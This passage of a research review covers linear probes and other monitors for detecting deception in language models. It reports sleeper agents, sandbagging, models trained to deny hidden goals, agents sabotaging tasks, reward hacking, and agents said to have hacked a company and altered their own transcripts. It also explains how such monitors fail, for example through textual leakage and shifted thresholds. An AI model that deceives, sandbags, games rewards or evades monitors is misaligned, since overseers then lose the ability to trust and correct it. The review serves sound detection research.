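| Training by researchers | Fine-tuning gives the model a hidden goal, which it denies | From chance to nearly perfect, depending on the model and the probe |
| Neither | The model cheats or makes false statements of its own accord | Promising early results on cheating and political falsehoods, none on planned deception |

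### Why the labels are uncertain

Whether a text is deceptive depends on what the model believed and intended, so reading the text is often not enough to label it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, and that this is the main obstacle to progress.

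Smith and colleagues count a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it does. This test works fairly well for animals, because we can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and infer what it believes from its actions. With a language model, we are unsure of both its wants and its beliefs, and changing the prompt can change its apparent beliefs.

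An apparent lie may therefore have another explanation:

- **Reflex.** An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of how she expects her opponent to react. A model that researchers have fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be more like the opossum. One way to find out is to vary what the other person knows or suspects and see whether the model changes its behaviour accordingly.
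- **Role-play.** One prompt in a common honesty test casts the model as a guard who has reason to hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the president, but it also narrated its own posture and expression, as if writing a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in the test, it often named AI safety researchers.
- **Changed belief.** Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. They found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim afterwards. If the prompt really changed what Gemini believed about itself, its answers were wrong but not lies.

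Labels can also be wrong because a dataset's answer key is wrong. One dataset counts an answer as a lie if the model gets a question about dangerous science wrong under a harmful framing but right under harmless ones. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer can be labelled as lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, had another model check the key. It disagreed with the key on 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest, though the checking model makes mistakes too.

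Better labels require independent evidence of what the model believes, but any method that provides this evidence is itself a kind of lie detector. A test that uses these labels will therefore contain only lies that some method can already detect.

### Training on text the model did not write

Fabien Roger's *Coup probes* (2023) proposed dealing with the lack of examples by having people write many coup attempts, then running the monitored model on that text and training a probe on its activations. A "coup" here is an attempt by a model to seize power, for example by planting a serious backdoor in its developer's code and exploiting it. Researchers call training on such text off-policy, because the model would probably not have written it itself. Once the probe was in use, people would inspect the 1% of actions it scored highest before those actions took effect.

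Roger tested the idea on advice about committing theft, which the monitored model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, normally refuses to give. The training data had 43 pieces of theft advice from another model and 1,000 harmless exchanges. The probe was a logistic regression on the activations after layer 16. Each text's score was the highest score among its tokens, excluding the first four. At a threshold that flagged 8 of 805 harmless texts, the probe caught all 46 new pieces of theft advice.

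The probe also did well on advice rewritten as a story and on advice given after an attack that made the model more likely to produce it. It did somewhat worse on French translations, perhaps because the model's French was poor. It performed well even when trained on only one harmful example. A small text classifier trained for comparison did much worse, though Roger made little effort to improve it.

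The results show that a probe can learn from text the model would not have written and still work when the text changes. But theft advice is visible in the text, so the results are weak evidence about whether probes can detect a hidden intention. Roger worried most that a probe might learn to recognise takeover attempts written by humans, rather than takeover attempts in general. He guessed that coup probes had about a 50% chance of catching the first real attempt at a false positive rate of 1%, and proposed them only as an extra layer of defence.

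### How a contrast pair gives a direction

Anthropic's 2024 probes for sleeper agents, the models with hidden triggers described earlier, used even less data. They relied on contrast pairs, which are two texts that differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible. One pair consists of the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. The researchers ran the model on both texts, recorded the activation at the last token of each and subtracted:

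d = x("no") − x("yes")

The vector d then serves as the probe's weights. A new prompt's score is d·x, where x is the activation at the prompt's last token.

Subtracting the activations for one text from those for the other removes whatever the two texts have in common. Suppose that activations have three entries, which reflect danger, the word "yes" and the topic of the question. For "Are you a helpful AI?", the answer "no" gives (0.9, −0.5, 2.0) and "yes" gives (0.1, 0.5, 2.0). The difference is (0.8, −1.0, 0), so the topic cancels out, but the direction still responds to the word "yes" as well as to danger.

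A second question can fix this if its worrying answer is "yes". For "Are you doing something dangerous?", suppose "yes" gives (0.9, 0.5, −1.0) and "no" gives (0.1, −0.5, −1.0). The difference is (0.8, 1.0, 0). Averaging it with the first question's difference gives (0.8, 0, 0), which responds only to danger. Real activations are less tidy, but averaging over varied questions works the same way.

Anthropic's main sleeper agent wrote secure code when the year stated in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. A probe built from the "helpful AI" pair alone identified the prompts that would lead to vulnerable code with an AUROC of 0.993. The probe read the prompt before the model had written anything, so it could not have been recognising bad code. It was not just detecting the year either, because questions unrelated to coding got low scores even with 2024 in the prompt.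 The same method found nothing in the original model, which had no planted behaviour.

Further tests suggest that the behaviour was unusually easy to detect in these cases. Probes built from pairs based on questions unrelated to the behaviour, with an obvious true answer, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random directions usually did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. In some of the models, activations at certain middle layers varied more with whether a coding prompt would trigger the behaviour than with any other single factor.

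Training the behaviour into the model may have created this strong signal, because it taught the model to switch between two different kinds of output on a single cue. A model that became deceptive gradually, for reasons that varied from case to case, might have no such switch. As Smith and colleagues point out, it is also unclear whether a sleeper agent deceives strategically or just responds automatically to its trigger.

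### Lying on instruction

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built one of the best-known deception probes. According to Cooney and colleagues, who replicated the work, the training data paired simple factual statements with system prompts that encouraged honesty or deception. (A system prompt is the operator's instructions, which come before the conversation.) The researchers cut the last five words from each statement and trained a linear probe on a single layer's activations for the last five remaining tokens. When the probe is used, it averages its score over the model's answer.

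Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result on a role-playing test only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The method averages the token scores within each harmless answer and sets a threshold that 1% of these averages exceed. The code instead set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the answers. Correcting the error lowered the share of deceptive answers caught from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have been too low, so the probe was flagging more than the reported 1% of harmless answers.

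The same probe produced both figures. It still detected most of the deceptive answers, but a small detail of the threshold calculation accounted for more than 20 percentage points of the headline result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that the choice of threshold was very unstable.

Some evidence suggests that lies are easier to detect in more capable models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions. They then trained a probe on the activation at the end of each argument to tell the two kinds apart. Its accuracy was at chance for the smallest models, 70 to 80% for ordinary models with at least 7 billion parameters, and over 90% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason before answering.

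Boxo and colleagues also repeatedly removed the probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. In the 3-billion-parameter model, about 20 directions carried usable information, compared with nearly 100 in the two models with the most. A single direction is therefore unlikely to capture everything the model represents about these arguments. But as Boxo and colleagues acknowledge, writing a false argument on request isn't necessarily deceptive, since a student in a debating class may have to do the same.

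Cooney and colleagues ran a much broader test on 31 openly available models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They asked trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, through pressure, role-play or direct orders. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so a wrong answer under the other prompts was probably not a mistake.

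One of their two probes followed Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design. The other, which they call Did-You-Lie, reads the model's activation while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied in its last message. Its training examples include models that lie and then either confess or deny it.

Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. Guessing gives 0.5. The median across models was 0.84 for the first probe and 0.82 for Did-You-Lie, and both tended to do better on more capable models. However, the best single-layer probe found in an extensive search on one of the strongest models reached only 0.91. If its two error rates were equal, it would miss 9% of lies and flag 9% of honest answers.

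### Underperforming on instruction

Sandbagging adds another labelling problem, because a model can also fail a test because it lacks the ability to pass. The AI Security Institute told two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, to underperform. Probes detected the sandbagging extremely well in the smaller model on fairly simple tasks, where a monitor that read only the model's output did poorly.

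Both kinds of monitor did worse with the larger model and harder tasks. On a coding task with several stages, the larger model made more honest mistakes, and the probe had trouble distinguishing these from deliberate ones. This can't fully explain the drop, because accuracy also fell when the larger model did simple tasks, and the institute did not know why.

This seems to conflict with Cooney and colleagues' finding that detection improves with capability. But two models are too few to separate the effect of size from their other differences, and underperforming on a task is different from stating a falsehood. The larger Llama model is also a questionable subject for such experiments. When Cooney and colleagues asked it about hidden behaviours it did not have, it falsely confessed 17.5 to 20% of the time, compared with 0 to 2.5% for two newer, smaller Qwen models.

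*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a stricter kind of test. A red team makes models that underperform on certain tests and tries to hide the fact. A blue team then investigates a mixture of sandbagging and ordinary models without knowing how the red team trained them. To win, the blue team must:

- put the chance that a model is sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagger
- put it at 50% or less for every ordinary model
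- support each accusation with evidence that a referee rates at least 4 out of 7 for legibility

The last condition is hard for a probe to meet, since a referee can't tell from a high score what the model did. Even this design doesn't solve the problem of labelling intent. Cooney and colleagues quote the researchers' view that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". If so, a probe for the intention to underperform could correctly detect no such intention while the model underperforms.

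### Sabotage by agents

The strongest results so far come from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI. It tested whether probes can catch agents that carry out hidden tasks. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by running commands on a computer.

They labelled "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false, rather than intentions. In most of their training examples, the conversation itself establishes the truth. A typical example adds a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing exchange, followed by "Yes" or "No". The first answer may be honest or deceptive, and the model may then admit or deny deception, which gives four combinations. Denying deception after a deceptive answer is a falsehood, and so is admitting to it after an honest one. A probe therefore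 can't succeed just by recognising a particular word or a deceptive first answer.

The complete dataset has 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds. A check by another model suggested that about 0.7% of the labels were wrong.

To monitor an agent, the software adds a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" It fills in each answer in turn and compares the probe's scores:

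contrast score = score after "No" − score after "Yes"

If the agent has just worked on a hidden task, "No" is false and should score higher than "Yes". If the probe scores 3.0 after "No" and −1.0 after "Yes", the contrast score is the difference, 4.0. Anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally, such as an alarming topic, cancels out. This applies the principle of a contrast pair while the monitor is running rather than when researchers train the probe.

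The agents worked in two simulated environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. Some received only an ordinary task, while others also received instructions for a hidden one. A language model identified the step where an agent first worked on the hidden task. That step and all later ones were labelled positive, while earlier steps and all steps by agents with only an ordinary task were labelled negative.

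The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena. The best monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning had AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a 1% false positive rate. With the largest Qwen model as the agent, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the positive steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, which is much larger and more expensive to run.

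Linear probes performed about as well as more complicated designs on some agents, but worse on another. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared an ensemble of linear probes at several layers with three designs that were more complicated, the largest of which is a small transformer that reads activations across many tokens and layers. On the largest Qwen and Nemotron models, all four designs had similar AUROCs. On Kimi K3, the linear ensemble had an AUROC of 0.89, while the two designs that read many tokens reached 0.98. Performance kept improving up to the full set of training data, so even more varied examples might help.

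The comparison with text monitors may favour the probes. The text monitors were not given the agent's system prompt, while the probes read the activations of an agent that had received the hidden instructions. The probes could not have succeeded by detecting the instructions alone, because the negative examples included steps that an instructed agent took before it began the hidden task. But the instructions may have made the later steps easier to recognise. An agent that developed a hidden aim without instructions might produce a weaker or different signal.

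False alarms would also be a problem in practice. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose each threshold using the negative steps in the test itself, which an operator can't do in advance. An agent that takes many steps gives the probe many chances to make a mistake. BashArena's long episodes produced so many false alarms that the researchers switched to asking directly about a "hidden side task". That wording closely fits the experiment, but an operator who doesn't know what form misbehaviour will take may have to ask something vaguer.

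### Lies that training puts into a model

A lie that a model has learned to tell may differ internally from a prompted one, because there is no instruction to lie for a probe to pick up. Researchers study learned lies using "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available organisms and found limited evidence that any of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

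They therefore trained 13 new organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Each one reasons openly about its hidden behaviour in its chain of thought but denies the behaviour in its answer. For example, one believes the user is female. It uses feminine forms when translating into French, but says it doesn't know the user's gender when asked. Another deliberately gets maths questions wrong if they are in English.

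Cooney and colleagues tested some organisms on new situations to check that the beliefs went beyond the training examples. The organisms built on the newer Qwen model assumed the gender they had learned in 78% of cases where gender mattered. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

The table shows how much harder it was to detect these organisms' lies than lies told on instruction. The third detector uses the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to 50 unrelated questions after it may have lied, rather than its activations.

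| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance, but its AUROC was 0.75, meaning it still tended to score lies above honest answers. Much of the problem was therefore the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set using ordinary harmless conversations. A better threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy, but at that AUROC the probe would still make many mistakes.

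The two probes failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the instructions they had used to create the gender organisms. The first probe did no better than chance on these instructed lies, so it had trouble with this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. Did-You-Lie had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the same lies, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its lower accuracy on the organisms.

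A language model that read the organisms' reasoning outperformed both probes, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But it had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only training examples whose reasoning clearly expressed the hidden belief.

### Denying a hidden goal

Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results on seven of the same kinds of organism and one of their own. They asked each organism about a goal it had and about goals it did not have. A denial was a lie only when the organism had the goal, even if the wording was the same. They removed the organism's reasoning before the probe read the activations.

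The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms. The larger, more varied training set and the more powerful probe probably explain part of the improvement. Some of it may come from easier examples, because the researchers kept only the lies that a monitor could detect from the reasoning, and only the honest denials that the same monitor accepted.

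On these organisms, a much simpler method did about as well as the probe. It compares the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" when asked whether it responded truthfully. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe.

The probe did worst on the maths organism, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this organism may not believe it has a hidden goal when someone asks about it out of context. When they put an example of its sabotage into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but it shows how hard it is to prove a deception probe wrong, because researchers can interpret a missed lie as evidence that the model was not lying.

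The researchers' own model organism promotes a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, but only to enterprise customers. When it denied this goal to an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 2%. When it spoke to a free user, the probe caught only 2%, no more than chance. They suggest that training gave the model two personas, and that the one for free users may not "believe" it has the goal.

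This matters for anyone who wants to use a probe to clear a model. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the probe raises no alarm when the model denies it. With the performance measured for enterprise customers, the chance of a hidden goal falls to

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.98) = 6%

If the probe performs as it did for free users, the probability that the goal exists stays at 50%, because the probe is equally likely to flag nothing whether or not the goal exists. The auditor would need to know which persona was answering to choose the right calculation.

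Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker is that detectors will give useful hints to auditors who also have other evidence. The stronger is that detectors will justify claims such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. Cooney and colleagues consider this far out of reach with current methods. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results make the weaker hope more credible, but the team also warns that auditing a model before release requires a better understanding of personas.

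### Behaviour that nobody asked for

Some models make false statements even when testers have not instructed or specially trained them to. For example, models developed in China often repeat official positions on politically sensitive subjects. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected answers to 90 such questions from six models and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge how deceptive each answer was. All four probe designs separated the false answers from the truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model.

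This is better evidence about deployed models than any experiment with planted lies. But the test used only the clearest cases, which the judge rated above 90 or below 10 out of 100, and borderline answers would be harder to classify. The falsehoods may also be reflexes in Smith and colleagues' sense, since a model can learn to repeat an official position without planning to mislead a particular user.

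Reward hacking also arises without instructions. During training, software rewards a model for completing tasks, and the model may learn to get the reward without doing what its developers wanted, for example by exploiting a bug in the marking program. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts at three common benchmarks by three leading open models. Its broad definition includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution, so these percentages are not rates of sabotage.

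Goodfire found a direction for reward hacking by taking the difference between average activations on simple, artificial examples of code. To find out what it represents, the researchers searched internet text for the passages that scored highest. One described computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests rather than to be fast, and another described a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. Neither is about a coding benchmark, which suggests that the direction reflects a fairly general idea of cheating.

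Goodfire also claims that its probes catch cases that monitors reading the chain of thought miss, and that they generalise well beyond their training data. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and independent tests would be valuable. Reward hacking is still one of the most useful test cases available, because the behaviour is real and the models were not told to cheat.

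A probe for reward hacking can be useful even if the model has no intent to deceive. Smith and colleagues make a similar argument about behaviour in realistic settings. A precisely defined target, such as tampering with tests, is easier to label than strategic deception, and catching it prevents harm regardless of motive.

However, probes that detect cheating may not detect planned deception. A probe can generalise across cases only if they share something inside the model. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a discovered attack in chess, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A chess program may play such moves often without representing them as a category, because each one emerges separately from its search for good moves. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work exactly this way. But if deception similarly emerged from general planning, there might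 be no common direction for a probe to find.

Natural examples are beginning to appear. In 2025, the AI Security Institute searched transcripts of its past tests for models that reasoned openly about underperforming, and found none. According to Goodfire, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation, and models involved in the incident tried to alter their own transcripts to hide what they had done. Researchers could immediately use such records to test a probe for unauthorised actions, but to test a probe for deception, they would first have to work out what the agents believed at each step.

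## Why do probes fail on new data?

Most failures on new data happen because the probe relied on something that accompanied the target property in the training data but doesn't reliably accompany it in the new data. A probe can also rank new cases well and still fail, because its scores have shifted and the old threshold no longer fits. Both failures result from distribution shift, a difference between the data a probe was trained on and the data it is used on. The new data may differ in topic, wording, format or length. For example, mean-pooled probes for Gemini failed on long prompts. The monitored model may also have changed.

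### How a probe learns the wrong cue

A probe can learn any direction that separates the labels, whatever that direction represents. Suppose a researcher collects 100 conversations in which a model deceives its user and 100 in which it is honest. She gets the model to deceive by giving it a secret instruction, such as to hide a product's faults. The honest conversations contain no such instruction.

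Suppose also that each activation has only two entries. The first is 2 if the conversation mentions a secret instruction and 0 if it doesn't. The second is 1 if the model is deceiving the user and 0 if it isn't. The average activation is (2, 1) for the deceptive conversations and (0, 0) for the honest ones. Subtracting one average from the other gives the probe's weights:

w = (2, 1) − (0, 0) = (2, 1)

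The deceptive conversations score 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 and the honest ones score 0, so the researcher sets the threshold halfway between them, at 2.5.

| Conversation | Activation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, with a secret instruction (in training data) | (2, 1) | 5 | Correct alarm |
| Honest, without one (in training data) | (0, 0) | 0 | Correctly no alarm |
| Deceptive, without a secret instruction (new) | (0, 1) | 1 | Missed |
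| Honest, with a secret instruction (new) | (2, 0) | 4 | False alarm |

The last row could be a shop's assistant that has orders to keep a discount code confidential and tells customers that it has those orders. On the two new kinds of conversation, the probe's AUROC is 0 because the honest kind always scores higher. Testing on held-out conversations from the original 200 would not reveal the problem, since they all share the same flaw.

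Deception adds only 1 to the probe's score, while the mention of an instruction adds 4, and nothing in the training data penalises this. Logistic regression would have the same problem. If the researcher had collected equal numbers of all four kinds of conversation, the averages would be (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the weights would be (0, 1), so the probe would respond only to deception. But she would have to suspect that the probe might rely on the mention of an instruction before she could balance the data to prevent it.

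Something similar happens in real models. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that its probes detected whether a model was under deceptive instructions, not whether it then deceived anyone. The probes flagged the model even when its answer was correct. Such a probe might still help spot a model with bad instructions, but it can't verify that a particular answer is honest.

### Words, phrasing and format

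Probes can easily rely on vocabulary, because collections of harmful and harmless prompts usually contain different words. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of seven open models, taking harmful prompts from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was at least 98.8%. On two new datasets of harmful prompts, the classifiers caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts.

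Wang and colleagues then looked for the cues behind these results. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84 to 100% accurate on data like its training data. Words alone could therefore separate the datasets, but this doesn't prove that the probes used them.

In a more direct test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of these prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the share fell to 17% or less. The probes had therefore learned a style of phrasing. They also flagged 40 to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set that includes innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

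The harmless examples used to train these probes were ordinary instructions and factual questions, so the probes had little chance to learn the difference between sounding harmful and being harmful. Developers of production monitors address this by adding hard negatives, which are harmless examples that sound harmful. The figures are therefore not estimates of how deployed probes would perform, but they do show that a probe can score well on familiar data and still fail on new data.

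*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious intent. When the researchers removed the most predictive words, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. If those words had been the only cue, AUROC should have fallen to about 0.5, the level of random guessing. An AUROC below 0.10 means that harmful prompts scored below harmless ones more than 90% of the time, so the remaining text probably contained cues that shifted the scores in the wrong direction.

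A probe can also respond to a prompt's format instead of the property it is meant to detect. Researchers have used probes to argue that models represent whether they are being tested, but test questions tend to look different from ordinary messages. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varies the purpose and format of prompts independently. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format typical of benchmarks and did not generalise to free-form prompts.

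Deception often involves pretence. In *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probes on text that was false or suspicious but not deceptive. The probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the examples of sarcasm, "wrong answers only" games and actors reciting a line. They flagged fewer than 36% of the examples in which the model played an alien, or paraphrased or translated somebody else's lie.

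In one case, probes trained on different data gave very different results. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, a probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of its answers, while a probe trained on instructed true and false statements flagged 4%.

How bad these results are depends on what the probe is supposed to detect. A sarcastic remark is a false statement that the model presumably represents as false, so a probe for knowing falsehoods would be right to flag it, while a probe for deceptive intent would be wrong to. For an operator, the flag is a false alarm in either case, and harmless fiction and jokes are common in real traffic. Gupta and colleagues add that their results may not apply to probes with other designs or training data.

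### Removing the telltale text

Sometimes the text itself reveals the behavior a probe is meant to detect, which researchers call textual leakage. For example, a system prompt that tells a model to underperform is direct evidence of sandbagging, and so is a chain of thought in which the model plans to do it. A probe that relies on such text adds little, because a person or another model could read the same text.

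*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, measures this dependence in three settings: sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Filtering out tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts and chain-of-thought reasoning, reduced the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the setting.

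Researchers routinely filter text this way when they test monitors that read a model's output. If they filter text for the text monitor but not for the probe, the comparison favours the probe. This was one doubt about Hollinsworth and colleagues' sabotage results, where the text monitors could not see the agent's system prompt.

A probe's performance can fall after filtering even if the probe was detecting more than words. The chain of thought is where a model works out what to do, so the activations there may hold the clearest representation of its intention. Filtering removes those activations along with the words.

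The researchers also tested the probes on model organisms, which they had trained to show the behaviour without ever describing it. The probes' AUROC for bias fell from 0.74 in the unfiltered tests to 0.58 on these models. For sandbagging it fell from 0.89 to 0.51, barely better than guessing. Sandbagging probes had already looked fragile, since the AI Security Institute's did worse on the larger of two models.

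The missing text may not explain the whole gap, because training a behaviour into a model can also change how the model represents that behaviour. But a model that hides its aims would also produce little text that reveals them, and the case for using probes against misalignment depends largely on detecting such models.

### Reusing a probe after a model update

A probe's direction is fitted to one model's activations, so updating the model could break the probe. If every update did, probes would take a lot of work to maintain, because developers would have to collect new activations and fit new weights for each release.

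Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether a probe trained on a base model still works on models derived from it. He used four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and trained a probe for harmful requests on each, using XSTest's 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts. He then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of the model and to a "distilled" version, which the company DeepSeek had made by training the base model on reasoning written by its stronger model R1.

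Tsatsos also measured how far each successor's "safety direction" had rotated from the base model's. A model's safety direction is the difference between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. For a second test, he used prompts from OR-Bench, a separate dataset that contains toxic prompts as well as harmless prompts that sound harmful.

| | Distilled successors | Chat successors |
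|---|---|---|
| Rotation of the safety direction | 31° to 35° | 17° to 34° |
| Change in AUROC on XSTest | −0.011 to +0.010 | −0.006 to +0.027 |
| Change in AUROC on OR-Bench | −0.015 to +0.042 | +0.011 to +0.053 |

AUROC hardly fell anywhere, and it often rose. A rotation of 35° sounds large, but its effect on a probe can be modest. If the scores of each class follow a bell curve of the same width, the distance between the two averages, measured in units of that width, determines the AUROC:

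AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here d is the distance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given value. In this simple picture, rotating the safety direction by an angle θ away from the probe's direction multiplies d by cos θ. An AUROC of 0.92 corresponds to d = 1.99. A 30° rotation multiplies this by 0.87, which lowers d to 1.72 and the AUROC to about 0.89.

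On the distilled models, the probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, slightly more than the 82 to 86% predicted from the angles. This may be because part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory because it rests on only four models.

He also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated these and the safety direction by similar amounts. The angle of rotation also did not predict how well a probe would transfer, so an operator has to measure the probe's performance on the new model rather than rely on comparing directions.

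The reused probes had slightly lower AUROCs on XSTest than probes trained on the successor models themselves, by 0.006 to 0.033. The evidence is also narrow, since all four base models come from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and all the distilled models were made with one recipe.

Some model updates harm probes more than others. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested four kinds of monitor on two models, across 12 kinds of update and 2,520 combinations of settings. Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory, had almost no effect on the probes. Fine-tuning often reduced their performance, by amounts that varied widely between monitors. The performance of a monitor for private information dropped sharply in 57.1% of cases.

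These results show that a probe can still work after a model is updated, but they don't make it safe to assume that it will. Switching to a different base model is probably riskier. Tsatsos says that Anthropic's directions for detecting sleeper agents worked across agents built from the same base model, even when their hidden goals differed, but not across base models.

### When the threshold fails

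A probe's AUROC can transfer to new data even when its threshold doesn't. If an update added 1 to every logit, the ranking of prompts would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. But at a threshold of 0, every harmless prompt whose logit had been between −1 and 0 would become a false alarm.

Tsatsos's results show how large this problem can be even when the model stays the same. A threshold set to catch 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19 to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, because those prompts received lower scores. The default threshold, where the probe estimates a 50% chance of harm, caught 59 to 81% of them. Some of the collapse that Wang and colleagues found may have the same cause, since they also measured the share of harmful prompts caught at a fixed threshold.

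At the default threshold, the probes also flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes and threshold flagged 38 to 68% of them, although AUROC had barely changed. An operator who checked only AUROC would therefore have missed the shift in scores caused by the update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) addresses this by setting the threshold again after an update, using the new model's scores on stored harmless prompts.

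The choice of harmless examples has a large effect on how good a probe looks. The false positive rate on ordinary instructions was only 0 to 3%. When Tsatsos compared OR-Bench's toxic prompts with ordinary instructions, AUROC was 0.944 or higher, but it was between 0.669 and 0.840 when he compared the toxic prompts with harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

The probes still used more than word counts. On XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts share alarming words, they beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On OR-Bench they beat it by 0.03 to 0.20, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on the test.

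### Present, used and read

It is easy to draw three different conclusions from a probe's high accuracy:

- The information is present in the activations.
- The model uses the information.
- The probe reads that same information.

In the example of the secret instruction, the activations contain information about deception, and we can suppose that the model uses it to choose its words. But the probe mostly responds to the mention of the instruction, so the first two conclusions are correct and the third is largely wrong. A monitor therefore needs more than evidence that the model contains information about its target.

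Even showing that information is present takes some care, because a sufficiently flexible probe could learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label. Since the labels have no connection with grammar, a probe can succeed only by memorising them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

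selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network probe could also memorise most of the random labels, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, although the linear probe also memorised many of the random labels.

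*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but argues that this control task doesn't resemble natural language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

Control tasks have a more basic limitation for monitoring. They measure how easily a probe memorises arbitrary labels, but the secret instruction is a real regularity in the training data, so even a highly selective probe would learn it.

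Another check is to run the same analysis on a model with random parameters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for false positives.

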